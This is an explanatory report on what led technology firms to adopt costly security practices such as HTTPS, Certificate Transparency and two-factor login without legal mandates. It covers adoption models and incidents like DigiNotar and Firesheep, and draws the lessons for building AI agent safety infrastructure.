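# What moved technology firms to adopt costly security practices without a legal mandate, and what that implies for AI agent safety

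## The five security practices and what counts as voluntary adoption

Since the mid-1990s technology firms have adopted several expensive security practices that no general law required. Five have a well-documented history. HTTPS is the encrypted and authenticated form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. Certificate Transparency is a public record of the credentials websites use to prove their identity. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password at login. Memory-safe programming languages rule out a common class of dangerous error. Bug bounties are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws. All five take money or effort, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm that pays. Firms often put them off for years and then adopted them after a trigger, which could be a public incident, a fall in price, or a demand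 from a company they depended on.

Firms that build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or making purchases, now face a similar choice about whether to build agent-safety infrastructure. This infrastructure consists of shared technical systems and procedures that could make agents identifiable, limit and record what they do, and stop them. A firm that builds it early bears the cost early, and much of the benefit again goes to others.

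### What each practice does and who pays

Plain HTTP sends pages, and whatever visitors type into them, as readable text. Anyone who controls part of the network, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and lets the browser check that the server is the one the visitor asked for. The browser does this using a certificate, a signed statement that binds a website's name to its cryptographic key. Certificates are issued by certificate authorities (CAs), organisations that browsers trust for this purpose. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, points out that an eavesdropper can still see the site's name. HTTPS also does nothing against an attacker who plants malicious code in the site itself. The site's owner pays for the switch, including the work of finding secure versions of every script the page loads from elsewhere,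 since browsers block insecure scripts on HTTPS pages, while visitors get most of the protection.

The security of HTTPS depends on the CAs. A CA that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a valid certificate for a website to the wrong party, who can then impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, CAs record the certificates they issue in public, append-only logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never ordered. The CAs and the few organisations that run the logs bear the cost, and website owners get the protection almost free. When Mozilla's Firefox began to require logging in February 2025, Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told website owners to expect "no particular changes" on their side.

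Two-factor authentication, which many firms call multi-factor authentication, protects accounts from stolen and guessed passwords by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone or a tap on a hardware key. A newer form, the passkey, replaces the password with a login key that is stored on the user's device and works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. The firm pays for software, devices and help for people who lock themselves out, and users spend extra time at every login. The firm benefits directly from protecting employees' accounts, but customers get much of the benefit from protecting theirs, and the firm risks losing those who find the extra step annoying.

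Memory-safe languages prevent most errors in how a program uses the computer's memory. In the older languages C and C++, programmers manage memory by hand, and a small slip, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, can let an attacker take control of the machine. Java and Python have long ruled out most of these errors, but they are slower and give programmers less control, so developers of operating systems and browsers kept using C and C++. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, considerably weakened these objections by doing most of its checking before the program runs. A firm that adopts a memory-safe language pays to retrain engineers and to make new code work with old. Users get devices with fewer exploitable flaws, and the firm has fewer flaws to repair.

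A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws of any kind that the firm's own engineers have missed. The firm pays for the rewards and for staff to read the reports, many of which are worthless. The outsiders earn money, often with a promise that the firm will not sue them, and users benefit once the firm fixes the flaws. A bug bounty is probably the easiest of the five practices to start, because it does not require any change by browsers, suppliers or customers.

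### The scale from free choice to legal mandate

Voluntary adoption means adoption that no law or regulator orders. Firms may still be under a great deal of pressure to adopt, so voluntariness is better treated as a scale. At one end, a firm adopts a practice because it wants to, and nobody penalises it for declining. Private requirements, which lie further along, are conditions set by a firm or industry body that others depend on, such as a browser maker or a card network. Legal mandates, which a law, regulator or court imposes, are at the far end.

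Private requirements differ widely in force. In interviews for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, a small firm was looking into Cyber Essentials, a government-endorsed security certificate, "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity expected insurance to be prohibitively expensive without the certificate. Google's requirement for websites is closer to an ultimatum. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that from 15 March 2027 the Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256, a widespread signature scheme. The change is part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. No law obliges the site's owner to get a new certificate, but an owner who wants Chrome's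 users has a little over three months from the announcement to do it.

The five practices sit at different points on this scale. Bug bounties and memory-safe languages are close to free choice. HTTPS started there but has moved toward being required. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Chrome by default asks every user for permission before it opens an insecure connection. Two-factor authentication spans the whole scale. Many consumer services leave it to the user, some software vendors require it for their customers' administrators, and European payment law requires it for many online purchases. Certificate Transparency is almost purely a private requirement. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, told customers in April 2026 that it would log every public certificate, including test certificates,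 from 1 June, citing Chrome's policy.

How voluntary a practice is can also differ between organisations. SIDN's *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* reports that in May 2017 the Netherlands put HTTPS on a list of standards that government bodies had to use or explain why they didn't. Officials then set a target of full adoption by the end of 2018. Progress stalled, and in 2023 a decree made HTTPS compulsory for those bodies, but not for ordinary Dutch firms.

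Calling a CA's compliance with Chrome "voluntary" stretches the ordinary sense of the word. The label is still useful here because what matters for AI agents is which pressures can work before a legislature acts, and a browser maker's ultimatum is one of them.

### How far each practice has spread

In the table below, a practice counts as common once more than half of the relevant users had it or, where nobody measured that, once it was normal among the firms concerned. The HTTPS date comes from Felt and colleagues, who found that most desktop browsing used it by February 2017. The recent figures come from the makers of Firefox and Chrome. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues) analysed reports from over 140 million Firefox users in January 2025, and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives Chrome's figures.

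Chrome began requiring logging in 2015 for extended-validation certificates, which cost more and involve more checks on the owner, and in 2018 for most others, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*. Okta, which sells login software, reports in its *Secure Sign in Trends Report 2024* (2024) that two-factor login at work "went mainstream" during the pandemic, as employees began to log in from home. Okta's later figures come from Liu (2025), in *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*.

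Memory-safe languages have been common in business software for decades, so the open question is about low-level code, where C and C++ used to dominate. The best evidence there comes from Android, Google's phone system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. According to another passage of that post, quoted in Slashdot's *Rust in Android*, 2025 was also the first year in which Android gained more lines of Rust than of C++. Other firms are earlier in the process. Slashdot's *Rust is Now a 'Tier One' Language at Microsoft* (2026) relays September 2026 news that Microsoft now ranks Rust beside C++ and C# among its main internal languages.

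| Practice | Available | Common | Best current measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 1994 | 2017, on desktop computers | Kerschbaumer and colleagues: about 92% of Firefox page loads, early 2025. Thompson and colleagues: from nearly 97% to over 99% of Chrome page loads on public sites, 2025 |
| Certificate Transparency | 2013 | 2018 | Chrome, Safari and desktop Firefox all require it of public websites |
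| Two-factor authentication | 1980s as hardware tokens; 2011 for all Google accounts | About 2020, at work | UK government: 47% of businesses, 2025/26. Liu: 70% of workplace users at Okta's customers, January 2025 |
| Memory-safe languages | 1995 (Java); 2015 (Rust) | 2025 for new low-level Android code; not yet for low-level software in general | Slashdot: more new Rust than new C++ in Android, 2025 |
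| Bug bounties | 1995 (Netscape) | Early 2010s, among large software firms | No shared measure; firms publish what they paid out |

HTTPS took more than twenty years to become common, while Certificate Transparency took about five. Part of the reason is that Certificate Transparency needed the cooperation of certificate authorities and a few browser makers, whereas HTTPS needed millions of website owners to act, most of whom had never thought about it.

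### Why adoption is hard to measure

The percentages above depend heavily on what the researcher counts. Felt and colleagues show this with two imaginary users, Alice and Bob. Both search Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the first nine results in the same order, all on plain HTTP sites. Alice opens each result in a new tab and keeps the Google page open, so her browser loads Google only once and 10% of her page loads count as HTTPS. Bob works in a single window and presses the Back button after each result, which loads Google again, so half of his page loads count as HTTPS.

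The Chrome team added a measure of the time each page spends on screen to remove the effect of tabs. Counting every request that a page makes distorts the score in a different way. If an insecure page makes one request and a secure page makes nine, the score is 90%, even for someone who spent equal time on both. For real users of Chrome on Windows in the United States in February 2017, the strictest count of page loads gave 63%, while time on screen gave 76%.

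Counting websites instead of visits produces even wider gaps. In the same month, 87% of the hundred most popular sites offered HTTPS, compared with 40% of a list of about a million. SIDN, the registry for Dutch .nl addresses, compared several later measures, which ranged from 48% to 98%. The 48% figure covers all .nl names, about 30% of which have no real website, while the 98% figure covers connections to a company that serves very popular sites.

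The Firefox figure of about 92% is lower than Chrome's mainly because 5.5% of the Firefox page loads went to addresses on local networks, such as a home router's settings page, where a trusted certificate is hard to get. Without those loads, the Firefox figure rises to about 97%, in line with Chrome's.

The figures for two-factor authentication are harder to reconcile. The UK government found it in 90% of large businesses and 43% of the smallest, while Liu found that the larger the organisation, the lower the share of users who log in with it. Both can be right because they measure different things. The British survey counts a business if it requires two-factor login for any of its networks or applications, so a large company can count even when only some of its staff use it. Liu counts individual users, and only at firms that bought Okta's software, and the very small firms that buy login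 software are not typical of small firms.

Raw totals are weaker evidence of adoption. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026 Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026) puts the number of passkeys in use at 5 billion, but one person may hold dozens, and the alliance exists to promote them. Cloudflare counted 5.5 billion entries in mid-2026 in a single Certificate Transparency log that it runs, but that total doesn't show what share of certificates CAs log. Browsers' refusal to open sites without proof of logging is much better evidence of that share.

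### What five histories can show

Even a perfect measure of adoption would not show what caused it. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that HTTPS use in Firefox doubled between 2016 and 2019. In those years free certificates spread, browsers reserved their newest features for secure sites, and search engines took HTTPS into account in their rankings. The researchers list all these changes but do not try to separate their effects. Felt and colleagues go a little further, crediting the growth among popular sites to public demand and the new browser features, and the growth among small sites to free certificates and to hosting companies that switched HTTPS on for their clients. This is plausible, informed judgement by people close to the events, but nobody could test it by observing the web without free certificates.

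Okta provides a clearer case because its change affected one group at a known time. In 2024 it made two-factor login compulsory for its customers' administrators, and by August 2025 all of them used it. Among ordinary workplace users, the share was still about 70% at the start of 2025. The result for administrators is unsurprising, since those who refused could not log in, and it is little evidence of how people respond to pressures they can avoid.

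The histories can establish the order of events, which rules out any supposed trigger that came after the rise it is meant to explain. They can make a cause plausible but seldom prove it. The five cases are also not independent, because Google runs the dominant browser, the Android system, a search engine that favours secure sites and one of the best-known bug bounties, so its preferences influenced nearly all of them. And the five are well known largely because they spread, so there is reason to examine schemes that did not spread just as closely.

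## Why firms wait: costs, benefits and the number of earlier adopters

HTTPS was available for more than twenty years before most desktop browsing used it, although nearly everyone on the web stood to gain from it. Each firm can weigh its own costs and benefits correctly and still put off a practice that all of them would like to see in general use. Its decision depends on who suffers when security fails, what buyers can see, and how many others have already adopted the practice.

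### Harm that falls on others

The person who could prevent a security failure often doesn't bear the loss. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates this with an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer owners might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machines, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. In these attacks, many hijacked computers flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. The computers' owners could prevent this cheaply, but the loss falls on the website's owner. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

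Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, had seen a similar pattern in cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, so bigger security budgets can't explain the difference, though four countries are a small sample and their banks differ in other ways.

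AI agents raise the same problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to control what agents may do, points out that the operators of agents' tools would have to build the permission checks, while others further up the chain would benefit from the added accountability. It compares this with the division of costs and benefits that slowed the adoption of website certificates and email authentication.

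### Quality that buyers cannot see

Some customers would pay for better security if they could recognise it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, and Anderson applied his argument to security. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are on offer. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers have much the same problem, because secure and insecure products look alike until someone attacks them. A firm that spends heavily on security may therefore have to charge the same price as a firm that doesn't.

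Independent testing is the usual answer, but Anderson thought it had gone wrong. Under the Orange Book, an American standard, the government tested products it meant to rely on. Under later European and international schemes, the vendor paid the tester and so had a reason to look for the one who would ask the fewest questions.

Akerlof's argument about used cars depends on sellers being well informed, but the Financial Cryptography blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security know as little as buyers. It cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, regardless of how much it spent or how many incidents it had. Those companies are mostly buyers of security, so the survey supports the claim about buyers better than the claim about sellers. If sellers do know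 that little, making them disclose what they know would not help much.

### A model of waiting

For many security practices, the benefit also grows with the number of other adopters. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, turned this into a simple model. Let x be the share of firms that have already adopted, c the cost of adopting, and B(x) the benefit to each adopter. A firm adopts when B(x) exceeds c. For the benefit they use a curve based on the work of Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, who argued that a network's value shows diminishing returns as it grows:

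B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

Here ln is the natural logarithm and M is the benefit to each firm once everyone has adopted. The definition of Q makes B(1) equal M.

Ozment and Schechter drew their curves without numbers, so the figures here are only an illustration. Take M = 3 and c = 1, which makes Q about 19.1. The first of many firms to adopt gets almost no benefit and pays 1. At 5% adoption the benefit is 0.67, still less than the cost. At 9% it reaches 1. This is the tipping point, the share of adopters above which adopting pays for the next firm without outside help. In general, it is:

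x = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)

Once more than 9% of firms have adopted, each new adopter makes adoption more attractive to the rest, until every firm has adopted and is better off by 2. No firm adopts while the share is below 9%, although each would gain the same 2 if they all adopted together. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem.

Cutting the cost from 1 to 0.5 lowers the tipping point to 3.4%. A penalty of 0.5 on firms that don't adopt has the same effect, because a firm's decision depends only on the difference between adopting and not adopting. Neither measure alone is enough for the first firm to adopt, because adopting isn't worthwhile until 3.4% of the market has done so. Both together are enough, because the penalty then offsets the whole remaining cost. A coalition of firms making up just over 9% of the market can also cross the original tipping point without a subsidy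 or penalty, by adopting on the same day.

### The extra cost of authentication

Practices that prove who sent a message are harder to start. Suppose Bob's email program can check signatures, and he receives an unsigned message with Alice's name on it. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery and Bob should reject it, but if she has never signed any, it may well be genuine. Bob usually can't find out which. If he accepts unsigned mail, forgers can leave off the signature, and his software achieves little. If he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who has not adopted signatures.

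That is a first-mover cost, a loss that a firm risks by adopting before others do. It is highest for the earliest adopters and falls to zero at full adoption. If it is 2(1 − x), the total cost in the example becomes 3 − 2x, and the tipping point rises from 9% to about 41%. A subsidy that halves the base cost lowers the tipping point only to about 30%. A reliable way to find out who has adopted would return it to 9%, because Bob could then reject unsigned mail from adopters and accept it from everyone else. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of names, would make this possible.

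Email shows the problem in practice. Three standards help a receiving server spot forged senders. SPF lists the machines that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a signature, and DMARC tells receivers what to do with mail that fails the checks. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (Hu, Peng and Wang, 2017) cites 2015 measurements that found SPF on 40% of the million most popular domains and DMARC on 1%. To find out why, Hu, Peng and Wang wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine answered. Most of the nine services checked incoming mail against all three standards, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records of their own. Unlike checking, which protects a firm's own users, publishing mainly protects other firms' users. One administrator said, "I am not motivated to set up SPF". Another was waiting for more people to adopt, and two pointed out that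 domains faced no penalty for not doing so.

Nine volunteers can't represent all administrators, but their answers are close to what Ozment and Schechter's reasoning would predict. Hu and colleagues also adapted the model to email, adding a cost that never falls to zero, because forwarding and mailing lists can make genuine messages fail the checks however many domains adopt. Adoption has still continued to grow. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains, with higher use among the most popular million.

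### SSH, a practice that pays inside one firm

SSH is a program for logging in to a distant computer over an encrypted connection. It replaced telnet, which sent passwords as readable text, and spread with very little outside help. Tatu Ylönen wrote it after an attacker captured passwords on his university's network, and released it in July 1995. *How and Why More Secure Technologies Succeed in Legacy Markets* (Rosasco and Larochelle, 2003) reports about 20,000 users by the end of that year and an estimated two million by the end of 2000.

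SSH needs software at both ends, as signed email does, but it largely avoided signed email's bootstrapping problem because most people logged in to only a few computers, often just one, and these usually belonged to their own organisation. A user needed only those few machines to run SSH, and a single administrator could arrange that. The organisation also bore the harm if it did nothing, because one stolen password could let an attacker take over a machine that many people shared. The cost and the benefit of adopting SSH therefore fell largely on the same party.

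SSH avoided the authentication problem in a similar way. The program records which servers have proved their identity and expects them to do so again, which works well when people return to the same few machines. Administrators could also simply tell their staff that the organisation had switched.

Other advantages of SSH had little to do with the number of users. SSH worked much like the commands it replaced, and it made it easier to run graphical programs on a distant computer and display them locally. The gain in security was also easy to state precisely, so buyers avoided most of the uncertainty of the lemons market.

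Rosasco and Larochelle compared SSH with secure file transfer, which offered similar protection but had made much less progress in replacing the old, unencrypted FTP. Several incompatible products competed to replace FTP, and none offered much beyond security. A stolen FTP password usually harmed only one user. The comparison is good evidence that security alone did not drive SSH's adoption, but two cases are too few to show which of the other differences mattered most.

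Even SSH did not replace telnet everywhere. In January 2026, after researchers found a critical flaw in a common telnet server program, TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* (2026) cited a count of about 800,000 telnet servers still open to the internet, many of them on older Linux systems, routers and other connected devices.

### Six remedies and the triggers they match

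Ozment and Schechter list six ways to overcome the bootstrapping problem. Each changes a different part of the model and corresponds to one of the triggers that led technology firms to adopt costly security practices.

| Remedy | What changes in the model | Matching trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Every firm that declines pays a penalty | A law, or a demand from a company that nearly everyone depends on | Gmail's authentication rule for all senders |
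| Partial mandate | A chosen group pays a penalty for declining | A private requirement on one industry or type of firm | Visa and Mastercard's demand that online merchants use HTTPS |
| Bundling | Adopters get an extra benefit | Useful features that come only with the practice | Browser features reserved for HTTPS sites |
| Adoption inside one organisation | The benefit does not depend on other firms | A firm's own evidence of savings | SSH |
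| Coordination | Several firms adopt at once, above the tipping point | A coalition or shared standard | The FIDO Alliance's work on passkeys |
| Subsidy | The cost falls | Cheaper or free tools | Free certificates from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority |

Ozment and Schechter dismissed the global mandate as unworkable for the internet because no government has authority over all of it. They did not consider that a private gatekeeper, a firm that others must go through to reach users, might have that reach. In 2022, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication on all incoming mail. Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. This drop doesn't show how many senders adopted authentication, because blocking their mail would also reduce the number. In February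 2024, Gmail added stricter rules for anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day, and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* warns of temporary and permanent rejections from November 2025.

A partial mandate leads other firms to adopt a practice only if it covers enough firms. The card companies' rule made HTTPS normal among online merchants, but other sites did not follow. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million registered names under .com alone. That is less than 1%, and in the worked example a share that small would give the next adopter a benefit of about 0.13 for a cost of 1.

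Adoption can stall inside organisations in a similar way. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, which made fax machines more useful to everyone else. Companies also adopted IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, to give their staff private connections to the office network. Outsiders gained nothing from these connections, so IPsec largely did not spread beyond this use. SSH did not need to benefit outsiders to spread, because almost every organisation with shared computers had its own reason to install it.

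Coordination takes work. Somebody has to recruit the partners, draft the agreement and make sure everyone keeps to it, because a firm that adopts while its partners hold back bears the early loss alone.

Security incidents are not among the six, probably because nobody can use them as a policy. In the model, an incident is best treated as a rise in the benefit firms expect from adopting. If M goes from 3 to 4, the tipping point drops from 9% to 3.2%, about as much as when the cost halves.

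### How far to trust the model

The percentages depend heavily on the shape of the benefit curve. Ozment and Schechter also discuss Metcalfe's law, under which each new member of a network adds as much value for a user as the one before. With the same M and c, that assumption raises the tipping point from 9% to about 33%. Halving the cost still halves the tipping point, and a penalty still has the same effect as a subsidy of the same size. The model is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting when a real practice will take off.

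The assumption that firms are identical matters even more. The general version of the model lets costs and benefits differ between users, but the curves assume they are the same. Suppose 100 firms have costs spread evenly from 0.02 to 2.00, so the average is still about 1. Adopting alone brings a benefit of 0.17, which covers the costs of the eight firms with the lowest costs. Once those eight adopt, the benefit rises to 0.93, enough for 46 firms, and with 46 adopters it is enough for all 100. If every firm had the average cost, none would adopt first. However, the first-mover cost of authentication prevents this chain reaction as well, because even the firm with the lowest cost would face a total cost of about 2.

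*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) starts from the same idea, that a few firms with low thresholds may lead the rest to adopt. In its simulation, firms respond more to adopters' visible success than to how many adopters there are. The paper describes a mechanism and does not forecast what any real industry will do. It also matters which firms adopt. *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems* (2026) weights financial institutions by how strongly their decisions influence others. The founding members of one scheme accounted for 42% of all influence on this measure, and the study concludes that their joint adoption on the first day carried the scheme past critical mass. Founders adopt first by definition, so this is weaker evidence about timing than it looks, but it suggests that a few well-connected members can influence adoption as much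 as many others.

Ozment and Schechter also treat the cost as fixed and assume that firms lose nothing by waiting. If tools get cheaper as more firms use them, firms have even more reason to wait than in the model. But the model may be too pessimistic in another respect, because its firms respond to the current number of adopters without anticipating what others will do. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled firms that do anticipate this, and if those firms are alike and know it, they all move to the better standard. On this view, firms wait because they are unsure of one another's intentions, and a credible public commitment might be enough to start adoption.

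The benefit may also fall as others adopt. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models computers that can catch viruses from each other. When enough others are protected, a firm is safer without paying, so it has less reason to pay. Lelarge and Bolot found tipping points as well as this kind of free riding. In some cases, a better security product led fewer firms to adopt it. Ozment and Schechter rule this out by assuming that an adopter's benefit never shrinks as others join.

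The model leaves out liability, which made a large difference to the American banks, and it also leaves out reputation. The administrators Hu and colleagues consulted thought that banks and social networks had a good reason to publish email records, because forged messages damage their reputations, while domains that send no mail had only a vague reason.

Finally, a firm has more than one decision-maker. One university administrator told Hu and colleagues that departments buy email services without telling the central IT staff, who must find every service before they can enforce strict rules. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be poor from well-known suppliers, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a study of Sigstore, a tool developers use to prove where their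 software came from, reports that organisations often declined it for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as their attitude to risk or the support they expected. Large organisations reported the most barriers. A lower price or more adopters may have little effect on firms like these.

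## Security incidents that changed company behaviour

In the model of waiting, a security incident raises the benefit that firms expect from a practice but doesn't create the practice itself. Four incidents between 2010 and 2013 show how much the response depends on what engineers have already built. After each one, large technology firms adopted or proposed a protection that no law required. Gmail made its change on the day the news broke, while the response to a break-in at a Dutch certificate authority took almost seven years to reach most certificates.

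### Aurora and Gmail's default setting

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems, in an operation that became known as Aurora. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reports that more than twenty other American companies were also attacked. Google also found that outsiders were routinely getting into the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists. On the day of the announcement, Gmail began turning on HTTPS by default for every user.

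*Default https access for Gmail* (Schillace, 2010) explains that Gmail had offered HTTPS as an option since 2008 but left the choice to users because encryption could make mail slower. In June 2009, a group of security specialists wrote to Google asking it to make HTTPS the default. One signatory, writing in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Open letter to Google*, thought the company only needed to edit a couple of configuration files. Schillace's team had studied the trade-off between security and speed for several months before announcing that HTTPS would be the default.

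Switching Gmail to HTTPS by default also did little to address the attack. Google believed that the intruders had most likely entered the activists' accounts through phishing or malicious software. HTTPS protects mail as it crosses the network and stops neither. The security writer Cluley, in *Gmail*, asked whether the timing could be a coincidence, while Prince (2010), in *Google Gmail Switches HTTPS to Always On by Default*, linked the switch to both the attacks and the earlier calls from experts. Aurora probably determined when Google made a decision it was already close to making.

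Google then published how much extra computing Gmail's switch to HTTPS had required. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft promises fix to Hotmail security this month* (2010) quotes Google's engineers, who needed no extra machines and found that encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on the servers facing users. Other mail services now had good evidence that HTTPS required little extra computing. But in early November 2010, ten months after Gmail's switch, Microsoft's competing service, Hotmail, still encrypted only the login.

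### Firesheep and the social networks

In 2010 Hotmail, like most large sites, used HTTPS for the login page and then returned to plain HTTP. After login, the browser identified the user by sending a cookie, a small piece of data from the site, with every request. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy an unencrypted cookie and take over the account. In October 2010 Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that let people do this without special skill. It worked on 26 sites at first, including Facebook and Twitter, according to Netcraft's *Firesheep brings session hijacking to the masses*. Butler and Gallagher (2010), in *Firesheep*, counted 919,997 downloads by early December.

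The affected firms already knew about the flaw. Esguerra, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that security specialists had worried about it for years. But now any user could see the problem and which sites had it.

The quickest fixes came from companies much smaller than Facebook. Butler and Gallagher's *Firesheep, three weeks later* named four sites from their list that had begun protecting users: GitHub, Dropbox, Slicehost and Pivotal Tracker. GitHub already sold full encryption to paying customers. Even so, Netcraft's *GitHub moves to SSL but remains Firesheepable* reported that its new HTTPS-only site exposed the cookies.

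Within two weeks of Firesheep's release, Microsoft promised to let Hotmail users encrypt their whole session, and it did so in November. The setting was optional, perhaps partly because turning it on broke some connections. According to eWeek's *Microsoft deepens Hotmail HTTPS encryption for security*, these included Microsoft's own link between Outlook and Hotmail. Butler and Gallagher doubted that Hotmail's more than 300 million users would know to turn the setting on.

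Facebook had started work on HTTPS before Firesheep brought it publicity. Soon after Firesheep's release, a spokesperson told Forbes that the company had been testing HTTPS and hoped to offer it as an option within months, according to Adweek's *Facebook Admits it Can't Yet Protect Users from Firesheep*. *Building More Secure Applications for Users* (Rice, 2011) announced the option on 26 January 2011. By then Facebook had a second reason to hurry. During the uprising in Tunisia that January, the authorities were thought to be deleting Facebook accounts, and eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security* relayed reports that the company had used HTTPS in its response. It is unclear how much Firesheep and Tunisia each contributed to Facebook delivering the option within three months.

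Facebook made HTTPS the default for all its users only in July 2013. *Secure browsing by default* (2013), by Facebook engineer Scott Renfro, explains the delay. Browsers block insecure content inside a secure page, so every outside developer whose application ran within Facebook needed a certificate, and the company gave them 150 days to get one. Setting up a full HTTPS connection also adds two round trips between the user and the server, which took about 40 milliseconds for a user in Vancouver and as much as 600 for a user in Jakarta. Facebook had to build equipment closer to its users to remove most of that delay. Some older phones could not use HTTPS properly.

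About 35% of Facebook use had moved to HTTPS by the time the company began switching people over. That is high for an optional security setting, but most users were still unprotected after the press coverage.

On 15 March 2011, Twitter added an option to always use HTTPS (Twitter, 2011). Dark Reading's *New 'Always use HTTPS' setting the next step toward default HTTPS* (2011) linked the move to Facebook's similar offer and to sharper criticism of Twitter for lacking one. Twitter made HTTPS the default in 2012.

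### DigiNotar and a remedy that did not exist yet

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated the break-in for the Dutch government and reported their findings in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder entered the outer network on 17 June, reached the part that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew of, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. On 28 August somebody published a false certificate for Google's domain that DigiNotar had missed.

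For weeks, attackers used a false certificate from the certificate authority DigiNotar to impersonate Google. Investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses among the victims, 95% of them in Iran. They identified at least 531 false certificates but could not determine the total, because DigiNotar kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Since nobody could tell which of its certificates were genuine, the only safe course for browser makers was to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether.

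DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. The Dutch government had also used its certificates, and Laurie reports in *Certificate Transparency* that the Dutch temporarily could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or purchase electricity on the international market.

Google learned that any of several hundred certificate authorities could issue a certificate for its domains without its knowledge. Ben Laurie, a Google engineer, reviewed the existing remedies and found none good enough to require of every website. With pinning, a site told browsers in advance which certificates to accept, but a site that lost its key would be unreachable until the instruction expired. Independent observers, called notaries, could record the certificates they saw around the web, but they could not tell a false certificate from one that a site had just renewed. Other proposals relied on DNSSEC, the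 signed directory of internet names, which few sites had adopted after more than a decade.

On 22 November 2011, 86 days after the false certificate became public, Laurie and Langley (2011) proposed in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* that every certificate should appear in a public log. An incident can therefore produce a new design quickly, although this one drew on existing ideas. Langley acknowledged in *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, that the proposal shared several ideas with Sovereign Keys, a scheme from the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

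Adoption of Certificate Transparency, the public logging of website certificates, was slow. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, dates the first standard to 2013, and Chrome did not require logging for all new certificates until 2018. Langley had expected persuasion to fail because of the experience with HSTS, which lets a site tell browsers to connect to it only over HTTPS. HSTS was easy to set up and its supporters had promoted it heavily, yet few sites used it, even among those that attackers had already targeted. He and Laurie therefore planned from the start to make logging compulsory eventually.

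### Snowden and the links between data centres

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked about the agency's surveillance. Later that year the press reported that the NSA was tapping the links between Google's data centres and those between Yahoo's. Encryption between a user and a website does not protect data on those links, because the company has already received the data and is moving it internally.

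Yahoo responded by promising to use HTTPS with longer, 2048-bit keys across its network by 8 January 2014 and to encrypt all traffic between its data centres by the end of March, according to the December 2013 news story *Microsoft to encrypt services, notify customers of gov't data requests*. The story also reported that Google was strengthening its encryption.

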